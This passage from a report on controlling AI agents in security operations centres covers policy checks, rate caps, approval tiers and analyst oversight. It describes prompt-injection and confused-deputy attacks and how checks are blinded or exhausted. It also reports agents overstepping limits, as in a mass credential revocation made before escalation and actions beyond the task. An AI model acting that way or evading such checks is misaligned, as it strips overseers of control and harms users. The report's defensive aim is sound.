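5. Execution: if the policy allows the action, the check issues a credential that works once, for this action on this computer, and soon expires.
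6. Verification: the check asks the endpoint product whether LT-114, and nothing else, is now isolated. A "success" message from the tool may mean only that the product has queued the command.

Fernandez's published sequence ends when the action goes ahead, so an organisation would have to add the verification step. The protocol also blocks every action if a component of the check fails. That is the safer default for an agent, but in a SOC it could leave an attack uncontained, so the system should alert a person immediately if the check fails.

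The check is only as reliable as its sources. Anyone who can edit the inventory can relabel a payroll server as an "ordinary laptop", so the agent should have no write access to the inventory, the change calendar or the policy itself.

### A rule for isolating a computer

The following rule is illustrative, but a policy engine could apply it almost as written.

The containment agent may isolate a computer without asking if:

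- the inventory lists the computer as an ordinary laptop
- the change calendar shows no planned work on it
- the endpoint product has matched a file on it to known malware within the last 15 minutes
- the isolation will end automatically within one hour
- agents have isolated fewer than five computers since an analyst last reviewed their actions

If any condition is false or the check can't verify it, the request goes to the on-call analyst. The check rejects isolation requests from any other agent.

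In the three requests below, the containment agent has a recent malware match and asks for one hour of isolation.

| Request | What the check finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate LT-114 | Ordinary laptop, no planned work, two earlier isolations | Allow |
| Isolate PAY-01, which the agent describes as a test laptop | The inventory lists PAY-01 as the payroll server | Ask the analyst |
| Isolate LT-207 | Ordinary laptop, no planned work, five earlier isolations | Ask the analyst |

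The agent's mistake about PAY-01 does no harm because the decision does not use the agent's description. The evidence for LT-207 is as good as for LT-114, and the two cases differ only in the number of earlier isolations. The decision on LT-114 may still be wrong, since malware matches are sometimes false. If it is, one person loses up to an hour of work, which the organisation accepted when it approved the rule.

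### Identity, permissions and tools

Each agent needs its own identity. If three agents share an account, the SOC can't tell which of them isolated a server, and it can't withdraw access from one without stopping the other two. The joint guidance recommends giving every agent its own keys or certificates, and regularly comparing the register of approved agents with the agents running.

Least privilege means giving each identity only the permissions its task requires. This is difficult with some products. For example, if a management console has a single role that can isolate, release and erase computers, an agent with that role can do all three. The organisation can instead give the role to a small gateway program that offers the agent only the isolation function. The agencies also recommend using short-lived credentials for privileged actions and prohibiting agents from changing their own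 permissions.

An allow list names the tools and versions that an agent may use, and the check blocks everything else. A list of forbidden tools is weaker because its author has to foresee every dangerous one. The guidance warns that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, which a malicious supplier could exploit if agents were free to find their own tools. An allow list gives little protection if a permitted tool can run any command the agent gives it, so each entry should be a narrow function with fixed parameters.

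The check has to examine permissions at every call. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a customer-support agent receives broad access when it starts and keeps relying on that initial approval. An attacker who has compromised a scheduling component uses the old permission to reach account-management functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Outdated permissions can also cause accidents in a SOC. For example, an approval given at 9:00 to isolate a server should no longer work at 10:05 if a planned migration began at 10:00.

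The organisation can also separate reading from acting. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest distinct roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In a SOC, a reading agent could search emails and logs but not change them. It would send an acting agent a short structured request containing a computer's identifier, a case number and the type of evidence, so the acting agent would never see the attacker's text. A deceived reading agent could still name the wrong computer, so the check must confirm the evidence at its source.

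### Caps on rate and total

A limit on each action fails when the same mistake is repeated. Suppose a faulty update makes the endpoint product flag a common program as malware on 400 laptops at six in the evening. Every laptop meets the first four conditions of the rule, and nobody checks the agent's work until eight the next morning.

| Limits in force | Laptops isolated by morning |
|---|---|
| One laptop per request | 400 |
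| The same, with at most five isolations an hour | 70 |
| The same, with at most five in total until an analyst reviews them | 5 |

The hourly cap gives people time to notice the error, but only the cap on the total limits the damage if nobody notices. Automatic expiry can't replace the cap on the total, because the agent can isolate each laptop again while the false match remains.

The cap can slow the response to a real attack. If ransomware reaches 40 laptops, the agent stops after five and an analyst has to decide about the other 35. An attacker might also trigger five false alarms to use up the cap before the real attack. The system should therefore page the analyst as soon as the agent reaches the cap, and request one decision for the whole group instead of one per laptop.

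Fernandez tested a protocol that gives each request a risk score, with and without a memory of earlier requests. The protocol allows requests that score up to 39, sends those that score from 40 to 69 to a person and refuses those that score 70 or more. In the main comparison, a script submitted 500 identical requests, each of which scored 35 on its own. The version without memory allowed all 500. The version with memory allowed the first two, then added 15 points for repetition, which raised the score to 50 and sent the next eight to a person. The eleventh request gained another 20 points for exceeding ten requests in a minute, so it scored 70 and was refused. After three refusals, a temporary lockout blocked the remaining 487 requests.

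These results follow from the scoring rules, so they show that the software applies the rules correctly. No model chose the requests, so the results don't measure how often a real agent would behave this way. Fernandez works for TraslaIA, the company behind the protocol.

An organisation can count requests without this protocol. Fernandez also tested Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine, which allowed all ten identical requests when it had no history. Once outside software supplied a running count, it refused requests at the threshold. The difficulty is keeping that count accurate. If two requests arrive together and the check reads a count of four for both, it will allow both and exceed a cap of five. Reading and updating the count must therefore be one indivisible step.

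The organisation also has to decide what counts as a repetition. The protocol's current version counts repetitions separately for each combination of agent, action and target, so an agent that isolated one laptop 500 times would trigger the repetition rule, but one that isolated 500 laptops once each would not. In a related test, ten near-identical requests for ten different targets did not trigger the rule. All ten went to a person only because each scored 55, and they would all have run if each had scored 35.

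An earlier version measured the request rate across everything an agent did. Eleven harmless reads therefore raised the score of an unrelated money transfer from 50 to 70, and the check refused the transfer instead of sending it to a person. A SOC needs a request counter with a scope between these two, such as one that counts all isolations, whichever computer they affect.

All the agents should share that counter. When Fernandez gave each agent its own counter, each one got two actions approved, so five agents got ten. Fernandez plans to add a shared counter for each resource or class of resource, but did not test this in the paper.

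### The confused deputy

Caps and narrow permissions limit what the agent can do, but someone with few rights can still trick it into using its permissions on their behalf, which is known as a confused deputy attack. In one scenario from the joint guidance, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow and sends the agent carefully written requests that lead it to change contracts and approve payments.

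A SOC agent that takes requests by chat is exposed in the same way. An employee under investigation might ask it to release a quarantined message or disable a colleague's account. The agent's identity is genuine and it has permission to do both, so a check that covers only the agent will allow either request.

The check should therefore require both the agent and the person asking to have permission. This prevents an employee who isn't allowed to disable accounts from doing so through an agent that is. Similarly, when one agent delegates work to another, Fernandez requires the second agent's permissions to be a strict subset of the first's, so that a chain of agents can't accumulate permissions.

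Many SOC actions begin with an alert and have no human requester. For these, the check can require that a detection rule has opened a case, and can restrict the agent to the computers and accounts in that case. The author of an email that the agent reads has no authority, but a model may treat the author as a requester.

### Text that attackers write

Prompt injection can reach a SOC agent through emails, support tickets, file names, logged commands and usernames typed into login forms. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, explain why this is more serious for agents than for chatbots. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can operate files, browsers and other tools. Hidden text may corrupt a chatbot's answer, but it can lead an agent with privileges to retrieve secrets or transfer data. If the agent saves the text in its memory, the text can also influence later cases.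 The paper is conceptual and reports no completed experiments.

Injected text could make a SOC agent take a harmful action, such as isolating a mail server, or ignore a real attack by treating the alert as a false alarm. An external check only reviews actions the agent requests, so it could block the isolation but would not catch the agent's failure to respond. Closing an alert should therefore require permission too. The check could let the agent close minor alerts by itself, require independent evidence for closing serious ones, and send a random sample of closed cases to analysts.

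The joint guidance recommends filters that look for malicious instructions, but says that input controls only partially mitigate the risks. Fernandez argues that defences within the model are not enough, citing benchmarks by Zhan and colleagues and by Debenedetti and colleagues in which leading models remained vulnerable across varied tasks.

The paper also simulates an injection against an agent with four tools, which look up the weather, read a user profile, audit a system and transfer money. The tools score 0, 15, 60 and 80 respectively when there is no history of suspicious requests. The script submits ten ordinary requests, then eight that an injected instruction might cause (five transfers and three audits), and repeats the ordinary requests an hour later.

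The check refused all eight requests from the simulated attack. The first two brought the agent to three refusals, including one from the ordinary phase, and the resulting lockout blocked the other six. Without a memory of earlier requests, the check would have refused the transfers and sent the audits to a person. The lockout had ended by the final phase, but the recent refusals still added 15 points to every request. This raised the score of system audits, which would previously have gone to a person, to 75, so the check refused them.

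The experiment did not test how easily text deceives a model, because no model read any text. The transfers would have failed even without an attack, since 80 is above the refusal threshold. Fernandez acknowledges that if injected text leads an agent to make a low-risk request, the check will allow it.

The lockout might help an attacker in a SOC. An attacker who provoked three refused requests would stop the agent from containing anything for five minutes, and the fastest intruder in CrowdStrike's 2025 figures needed only 27 seconds to reach a second system. Suspending only the tool and case involved, and calling an analyst, would be safer.

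An organisation can test how easily its agent is manipulated by placing harmless test instructions in sample emails, logs and tickets. It should run each sample many times, with and without filters, and record how often the agent follows the instruction and how often the resulting request passes the external check. The first rate measures the model's vulnerability, while the second is closer to the organisation's actual risk.

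### Dry runs and simulation

An action can satisfy every rule and still have unexpected consequences. In a dry run, software reports what an action would do without carrying it out. A simulation goes further by applying the action to a model of the network. Either can reveal, for example, that other systems depend on a computer that the inventory lists as ordinary.

*AgentSOC* combines a simulation with a method for ranking responses. A language model suggests several explanations for an alert. Software compares each explanation with a map of network connections and access rights, and discards those that the map rules out. It then scores the possible responses:

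score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact

In the paper's worked case, a finance employee's account requests access to a database server that it has never used before.

| Response | Containment | Business impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the employee's workstation | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.599 |
| Disable the account | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.498 |
| Keep monitoring | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.105 |

The system recommends isolation after about half a second of processing. But the formula has no term for the probability that the attack is real, so with the same inputs isolation would score 0.599 whether that probability was 5% or 95%. The system also ruled out a misconfiguration, the innocent explanation, because its map showed no service or scheduled task linked to the account. An incomplete map would produce the same result for an innocent user, so a feasibility check can make a mistaken agent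 look more certain.

The test used 5,000 login events from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an invented network of 50 nodes and this one worked case. Every response was a dry run, so the paper provides no evidence that the predicted business impact matches the actual impact when an agent isolates a computer. Automatic execution, monitoring of the results and rollback are only proposals.

*SENTINEL-RL* proposes a more ambitious simulation, a "digital twin" that mirrors the current network and checks each containment action for cascading failures, but the paper reports no test of the twin. In detection tests on recorded attacks, the system found 87% of the attacks, and 91% of its positive verdicts were correct. The median time from the first warning sign to a recommendation was 6.3 seconds, but the breakdown of that time includes neither the simulation nor a person's approval.

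The same design has a simpler control. The software doesn't give the agent the option to deliver a verdict until it has evidence from at least two sources. The paper is less clear about containment. One passage requires a human click before any change to infrastructure, while another lets reversible containment run after an automated review, so an organisation that copied the design would have to choose between them.

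Simulation is better at predicting an action's harmful effects than at detecting that the agent misread the alert. Isolating an innocent employee's laptop would pass a simulation because no other system depends on it. The network model also goes out of date, and conditions can change after the simulation, so the external check should recheck the important facts just before the action runs.

### A check that never refuses

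A long period without refusals may mean that the agent is behaving well, or that the check no longer receives the information it needs. Fernandez describes a hypothetical SOC in which software reduces noise by removing details from alerts, including the importance of each asset and any record of earlier violations. Without those details, every request looks harmless, so the check approves them all and a manager is reassured by a log with no refusals.

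An experiment reproduced the effect with 20 requests. The check initially refused 7 and sent another 7 to a person, but it allowed all 20 after the script removed the risk information. When the information disappeared gradually over five batches, a monitor that tracked the share of flagged requests raised an alarm at the second batch, when the check was still refusing or referring 57% of requests.

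Such a monitor may also raise an alarm just because the agent has improved. Regular test requests give a clearer signal. For example, the SOC could submit a request every day to isolate a dummy payroll server. If the check ever allows it, the team knows that something is broken. In the experiment, once the risk information was restored, the check refused all 60 test requests, which showed that its rules still worked and that the fault was in its inputs.

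### Do strict rules defeat the purpose of an agent?

Organisations choose agents because the author of a playbook can't foresee every case. If an agent is allowed to take only listed actions, under conditions set in advance, it may seem to cost more than a playbook and offer little extra.

The rules in this section leave an agent most of its flexibility because they restrict changes to systems much more than they restrict investigation. An agent that traces a fraudulent invoice from a laptop to two other mailboxes needs permission to search those mailboxes, but it still chooses which records to search, in what order, and what to conclude from them. Nobody has to predict where the investigation will lead. The rule for isolating a computer also doesn't require a particular kind of attack or method of discovery.

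Limiting the agent to a list of approved actions does make it less flexible. Suppose the agent finds that an intruder has set up automatic forwarding from an employee's mailbox. Removing the forwarding rule would stop the leak with less disruption than disabling the account, but that action is not on the list. The agent has to ask, and if nobody answers, the leak continues, so the rules have made this response worse. The organisation can add a narrow tool that removes forwarding rules and saves a copy of each one, but only after the case has shown that it is needed.

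Stricter rules disrupt more legitimate work when more legitimate requests fall near the limits. Fernandez varied the score thresholds on a constructed set of 20 requests. Lowering them by ten points sent one more request to a person and refused none that the default settings allowed. The set is too small and artificial to predict the disruption in a real SOC. A team can get a better estimate by running its proposed rules against several months of past cases and counting how often an analyst would have had to step in. If the rules would have blocked many sound actions, the team can look for a narrower tool or a gentler form of containment before it raises the limit.

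## When does human approval help, and what earns an agent more freedom?

An external check can refer a risky request to an analyst, but this helps only if the analyst answers in time and can tell when the request is wrong. Experiments suggest that people miss many bad requests. Approval therefore works best when the team reserves it for a few serious actions and gives the analyst enough information to judge each one. The team should also test its approvers as it tests its software. An agent can earn permission to act without approval by building a record of actions that someone has checked.

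### Before, during or after the action

Suppose an agent is about to isolate a laptop. With approval beforehand, the agent waits at an approval gate until a named person permits the action. With supervision, the agent acts while an analyst watches and can interrupt it. With review afterwards, an analyst checks the isolation, perhaps the next morning.

Approval gates, supervision and later review differ most when nobody responds. With an approval gate, the laptop stays connected and a real attack can spread. Under supervision, the agent isolates the laptop whether or not that was justified. A later review can't prevent the first mistake, but it may stop the agent from repeating it.

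Supervision suits actions that take some time. If an agent is removing a message from 3,000 mailboxes in batches of 100, an analyst who notices an error early can stop the agent before it reaches most of the mailboxes. Isolating one laptop takes seconds, so the analyst can only reverse it afterward.

The supervisor also needs time to understand the case. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring the time to "competent control" separately from the time to acknowledgement, and recording what the agent does during the delay. An analyst might acknowledge an alert within a minute but need ten more to work out what the agent has done.

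### Three tiers of approval

Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, propose three tiers for agents in the SOCs of financial institutions:

| Tier | Typical actions | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searching permitted records, looking up addresses, summarising, triage | Nothing |
| 2 | Reversible containment, other medium-impact actions, drafting a notice to a regulator | An analyst's countersignature |
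| 3 | Actions that are severe, hard to reverse or affect customers, and containment with side effects | Explicit approval from a named person, with a recorded justification |

In one example, an email appears to impersonate a client and requests a transfer of €184,000. The agent is 71% confident, rates the severity as medium and proposes holding the payment. The action is reversible, but it falls in tier 2, so the agent waits for an analyst.

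These tiers are stricter than the defaults suggested earlier for an ordinary company, which let an agent isolate a few laptops by itself. Under this design, even a reversible isolation needs a countersignature, including outside working hours.

The design also lets the main agent choose the tier, based on the type of action, the severity, its own confidence and whether the action is reversible. The external check should set the tier instead, for the same reason that it doesn't rely on the agent's description of a target. Fatouros and colleagues have not tested the design, so they have no evidence yet that a countersignature or a written justification makes approvers more careful.

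### What the approver needs to see

A prompt that says "Isolate ORD-02? Yes/No" asks the analyst to trust the agent. Kang and colleagues, whose SecODD framework supplied the operating envelope, would show the affected assets, the signs of uncertainty, the consequences and the options for rollback and override. An illustrative request to isolate an order server might contain the following:

| Information | Example |
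|---|---|
| Exact action | Isolate ORD-02 from the network for 30 minutes |
| Evidence | A file matched known malware at 02:14, with a link to the endpoint product's record |
| Affected assets | ORD-02 and the website that depends on it |
| Uncertainty | No second source confirms the match, and the change calendar last updated at 22:00 |
| Consequences | Customers can't place orders. Without isolation, the malware may reach the payment database |
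| Means of reversal | An analyst can release the server in two minutes, but can't recover missed orders |

As with the external check, the software should take these facts from the systems that hold them, not from the agent. The approval should cover only the action shown on the screen. If the agent later changes the target or the duration, it has to request approval again.

Sometimes the approver also needs to know what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so nothing in the final request looks wrong. A SOC agent could similarly copy private emails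 into a file and ask to upload it to an outside scanning service.

They tested four ways of presenting such requests. Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each judged 12 requests involving email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests were unsafe. Each volunteer saw only one of the four formats.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
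|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information, but took about twice as long. After adjustment, stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but this benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best display, the volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. The study took place outside security, so its percentages may not apply to trained analysts.

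Analysts also need evidence they can check quickly. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an AI companion for a university SOC that could search records and draft reports but couldn't change any system. At first it presented its search results as text, and analysts used it on only three tickets in four weeks. After the researchers added screenshots of the source pages, analysts used it on 105 tickets in about nine weeks. The study had no comparison group, but it's plausible that the screenshots increased use. A language model can invent a sentence about a search result, so a screenshot taken by separate software helps by letting the analyst see the result itself.

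### Can anyone intervene in time?

The intervention probability in Kang and colleagues' accountability formula is the chance that a qualified person can override the agent before a deadline:

P_int(s, t) = Pr[qualified override within τ_O | s, t]

Here *s* is the agent's control state, *t* is the time and τ_O is the deadline. A team can estimate the probability from its response logs, tests of the override channels and records of who was on call. The framework also uses the 95th-percentile override delay, the time within which 95% of overrides arrive. Human oversight passes this part of the audit if that delay does not exceed τ_O.

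An average can hide the slow cases. Suppose the deadline is ten minutes and a SOC has measured 100 responses:

| Shift | Responses | Delay for each |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 90 | 2 minutes |
| Night | 10 | 40 minutes |

The SOC fails the test because the 95th of the 100 delays, sorted from shortest to longest, is 40 minutes. The mean looks safe at (90 × 2 + 10 × 40) / 100, or 5.8 minutes. The intervention probability is 90% overall, 100% during the day and zero at night.

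The 95th percentile can also hide delays on one shift. If only four of the 100 responses had come at night, the 95th percentile would have been two minutes, and the SOC would have passed even though nobody on the night shift met the deadline. The team should calculate the figures separately for each shift. It should also count unanswered requests as failures, because leaving them out would remove the worst cases.

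The deadline for approving containment depends on how quickly an attack could spread, while the deadline for intervening as a supervisor depends on how quickly a wrong action does harm. Requiring approval when nobody is available to give it only delays the response. If the night shift can't meet the deadline, the organisation can pay for on-call cover, choose a less disruptive action or authorise a narrow action in advance.

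### Scenario B: an escalation that came after the action

In Kang and colleagues' Scenario B, the mass lockout described earlier, a drifting clock leads an agent to revoke every credential in the organisation. One-time login codes depend on the current time, so a burst of failed codes can mean either clock drift or credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen passwords in bulk. The agent assumes an attack, revokes the credentials, and only then escalates the case to a person.

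A person could have compared the clocks or asked the maintenance team. But users had already lost access by the time of the escalation, and the supervisor might have been unable to log in to repair the damage. The incident fails the audit because the action fell outside the envelope and nobody approved it first. The agent also had no signal that maintenance was under way and no cap on the number of accounts it could act on, and nobody had tested how it would respond to clock drift.

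The framework requires two approvals for serious actions affecting identities. These should come from the SOC supervisor and the person responsible for the identity system, who is likely to know about the maintenance. Two SOC supervisors reading the same summary could easily make the same mistake. If the agent receives a maintenance flag or detects a clock problem, it must return to giving advice or halt.

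Advance authorisation would have been a poor substitute for approval at the time of the action. The person signing it might have imagined a real attack and reasonably agreed that the agent should stop it, without knowing that a clock would fail three months later.

### Do analysts catch an agent's errors?

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the best available experiment. In it, 167 professional security analysts each classified 25 reported emails as malicious or not. Of these analysts, 56 saw verdicts and explanations from Microsoft's phishing agent, and a control group of 52 worked without them. The remaining 59 received the emails in the agent's order but didn't know that an agent was involved. Bono, who works for Microsoft, planted two wrong verdicts in each queue.

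| Planted error | Analysts who missed it with the agent's verdict | Analysts who got the same kind of email wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email labelled harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email labelled malicious | 54% | 48% |

The difference in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance, but the one in the second row could easily be. Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. That may be right, but it shouldn't much reassure an organisation that relies on approval to prevent wrong deletions. Analysts accepted more than half of the malicious verdicts that were wrong, so they would probably have approved deleting many of those emails.

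Some of the first difference may come from the order of the emails. The analysts with the agent saw its "malicious" verdicts first, so the missed attacks came later in their queues. They had also learned that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct 95% of the time, which gave them good reason to trust it. Such trust works well for most emails but fails when the agent misses an attack.

Bono recommends letting the agent close apparently harmless emails without human review, since analysts usually agree with it. Skipping that review accounts for most of the productivity gain in the trial, where analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. But the control group caught 83% of the malicious emails used for the planted errors. A SOC could keep much of the gain and still look for missed attacks by having analysts judge a random sample of closed emails without seeing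 the agent's verdict.

Analysts in the university SOC were more willing to overrule their companion. Banstola and colleagues studied 108 tickets handled by six experienced analysts, who reused at least some of the companion's text in 91% of cases but kept its verdict in only 67%. They removed its recommended action from 34 tickets. They also closed as harmless 26 of the 40 alerts that it had called uncertain. Fifteen of those 26 involved the same tunnelling service, which students on the campus commonly used. A person can supply this kind of local knowledge when the agent's tools can't.

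The study doesn't establish how often the analysts were right. They saw the companion's draft before deciding, and nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets. The analysts also chose when to use the companion and signed the final reports, which may have made them more careful than someone clicking through a queue of approvals.

Interviews suggest how reviewers can become less careful. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) spoke to 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost every interview. One manager described people skipping a review because the model had worked well, then doing so "again and again". Participants blamed time pressure, fatigue and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when an AI system shares the decision. These are opinions about risk, so they don't provide an error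 rate.

Alert fatigue, the loss of attention caused by too many alerts, probably makes the problem worse. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on automated triage, cites earlier research on SOCs where large numbers of alerts and frequent false positives create a lot of manual checking. An agent that replaces 100 alerts with 100 approval requests may barely reduce that work.

### Evidence from outside security

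The largest test of approval comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. In a separate experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work and, once per session, saw a clearly dangerous command on screen in place of the real request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

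Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company published these figures to justify making the check the default, and the testers had less to lose than if they had been working on their own projects. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Asking people to approve fewer actions doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Another group first wrote rules for which types of action to allow, forbid or send to them for approval. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group approved 66.8%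 of the excessive actions it was asked about.

That group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so it postponed most decisions. The result doesn't disprove approval fatigue, because 18 requests are too few to tire most people. Some of the extra actions, such as buying $12 of travel insurance, may also have seemed helpful. Yan recruited additional participants only for the group that wrote rules, which makes the comparison less reliable than a fully randomised one.

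Medical research gives another measure of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts made 560 assessments with AI advice. In 38 of them, or about 7%, wrong advice led the experts to change a correct initial judgement. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent but appeared to make the errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was correct, so it isn't comparable with the 46% in Bono's trial.

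Expertise may reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. The evidence of bias was weaker when experts performed tasks from their own work. But Bono's participants, who were professionals doing a familiar task, still missed many of the attacks that the agent had labelled harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so a SOC needs to measure the bias among its own approvers.

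### Approve every step or only the serious ones?

If an analyst approves every step, nobody has to predict which steps will matter, and the analyst might notice a bad plan before it does harm. The analyst could also notice an agent doing more than anyone asked while staying within its permissions, behavior that several participants described in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners.

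Reviewing every request takes a lot of analyst time, however. Suppose an agent makes 40 requests in each of 50 cases a day. If an analyst spends 33 seconds on each request, close to the median for the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study, the 2,000 decisions take more than 18 hours. If the analyst approves only one consequential action per case, this takes less than half an hour. The analyst could then spend several minutes on each decision and still finish sooner than by reviewing every request.

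People may also turn off approval requests when they get too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those, users had allowed actions to run without asking. In 31 cases, which may overlap with the 80, the request showed a command without explaining its effect. The reports show how a strict approval policy can lead to actions running without any approval, but they don't measure how often agents cause problems.

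A SOC should therefore require human approval only for consequential actions and use the external check for everything else. That check needs to track how the agent obtained any data it tries to send, or the invoice example could happen without any step looking serious. Caps should still apply after approval, since approvers will miss some errors.

Asking an analyst to approve the whole containment plan at once may also help. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this doesn't prove that they are better at finding dangerous actions when they review whole plans. Still, an analyst who sees that an agent intends to disable three accounts and then delete their mail can judge the steps together.

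To test whether approval works, the team can plant wrong proposals among the real ones, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests, and use software to block the planted ones from running. If analysts approve 8 of 20 planted proposals, they catch only about 60% of such errors. The team should also check rejection rates and response times. If an analyst approves a server isolation in three seconds, the agent is in effect acting alone.

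### From shadow mode to acting alone

In shadow mode, the agent proposes actions while people do the work. Analysts should decide before they see the proposals, since Bono's results suggest that seeing a wrong verdict can influence them. Someone then compares the two sets of decisions. A third person should settle the disagreements, because analysts make mistakes too. Bono estimates that only 42% of the emails that unaided analysts called malicious actually were.

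The university study's results can help a team decide what to delegate, although it was not a pure shadow trial because analysts saw the companion's drafts. The companion called 70 alerts uncertain or malicious, and the analysts removed its recommended action from 34 of them, in two cases because someone had already taken the action. An agent that writes reusable reports may still be poor at choosing actions, so the team should evaluate the two separately.

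Banstola and colleagues released the companion in phases. Two researchers who worked in the SOC used it first, and experienced analysts received it after the researchers had come to rely on it. An organisation that wants its agent to isolate ordinary laptops could use the following illustrative stages:

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Proposes isolations that analysts don't see | Few wrong proposals in several hundred settled cases |
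| Approval | Isolates a laptop after an analyst approves | Later investigation confirms the isolations, and analysts catch most planted errors |
| Pilot | Acts alone on 50 laptops | Someone reviews every action and finds very few errors |
| Limited authority | Acts alone on all ordinary laptops, within the caps | Sampled reviews remain satisfactory and a named person renews the authority |

The pilot group should include different departments. IT staff can recover easily from a mistaken isolation, but they run unusual software, so a pilot with only their laptops might not be representative of the rest of the company.

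A long run of approvals is weak evidence that the agent is ready to move to the pilot. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. An approval counts towards the agent's record only if someone later investigates whether the action was right.

Sampled review has limits too. If an agent makes a mistake in 2% of its actions and an analyst checks 50 at random each month, the chance of finding no mistakes in a given month is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. One clean sample is therefore only weak evidence that the agent is reliable, and the team should combine several months of samples before relying on them. The team can also review all of the most serious actions and sample only the routine ones.

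### What 300 clean actions show

Suppose each action has the same probability *p* of being wrong, and the outcomes are independent. The probability of *n* correct actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of *p*, this gives approximately:

p = 3/n

| Correct actions without an error | Approximate upper limit on the error rate |
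|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an agent's true error rate were above 1%, it would complete 300 actions without a mistake less than 5% of the time. A clean run of 300 therefore puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 1%, but it doesn't show that the agent never errs. An agent with a 1% error rate would still make about ten mistakes in its next 1,000 actions. If the team finds one error among the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

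The team has to define an error before counting errors. Under the cost rule described earlier, isolating an innocent person's laptop can be a reasonable decision when the evidence is suspicious. The team might therefore count isolations that a well-informed analyst would have rejected on the same evidence, and separately count those that interrupted innocent users. Actions that nobody has investigated belong in neither count.

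This method works better for laptops than for servers. An agent that isolates ten laptops a day could complete 300 isolations in a month. If it proposes two server isolations a month, it will need twelve and a half years to reach 300. Exercises can add some evidence, but isolating production servers should normally continue to require approval.

The number of correct actions can also overstate the evidence. If an agent correctly isolates 300 laptops in response to one malware alert, the team has learned mostly that the agent handled one alert well, because the 300 actions were not independent tests.

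### When authority should shrink

Suppose an agent has completed 300 clean isolations when its supplier replaces the model. The team has no record of isolations by the new model, so the 1% limit no longer applies. The new model may be better on average but fail on a type of alert that the old one handled well. Changing a prompt or tool can have the same effect. In the university SOC, analysts wrote their own prompts and could choose between models, so the 108 tickets don't measure the performance of one fixed agent.

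After an agent changes, the organisation should return it to approval or shadow mode. The organisation can then run the changed agent on old cases with known outcomes, which may take hours instead of months. This can reveal that the new model is worse, but good results on old cases are weaker evidence than good results on new ones, because attackers may have changed their methods since.

The inference also fails if the environment changes while the agent stays the same. An agent's record on office laptops does little to predict how it will perform on laptops in a newly acquired factory. Moving to a different email service could alter the evidence the agent receives, and an attacker who learns the agent's rules may create cases that it handles badly.

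An agent should also lose authority when it makes errors, but a single mistake may be bad luck. Suppose an organisation accepts a 1% error rate, its agent isolates 100 laptops each quarter, and the agent needs human approval again after three wrong isolations in a quarter. An agent with a 1% error rate would have about an 8% chance of losing its authority in any quarter, compared with about 88% for an agent with a 5% error rate. For a serious error, such as isolating a server outside its limits, one occurrence should be enough. The team also needs the results of its sampled reviews, because people reverse only the errors they notice.

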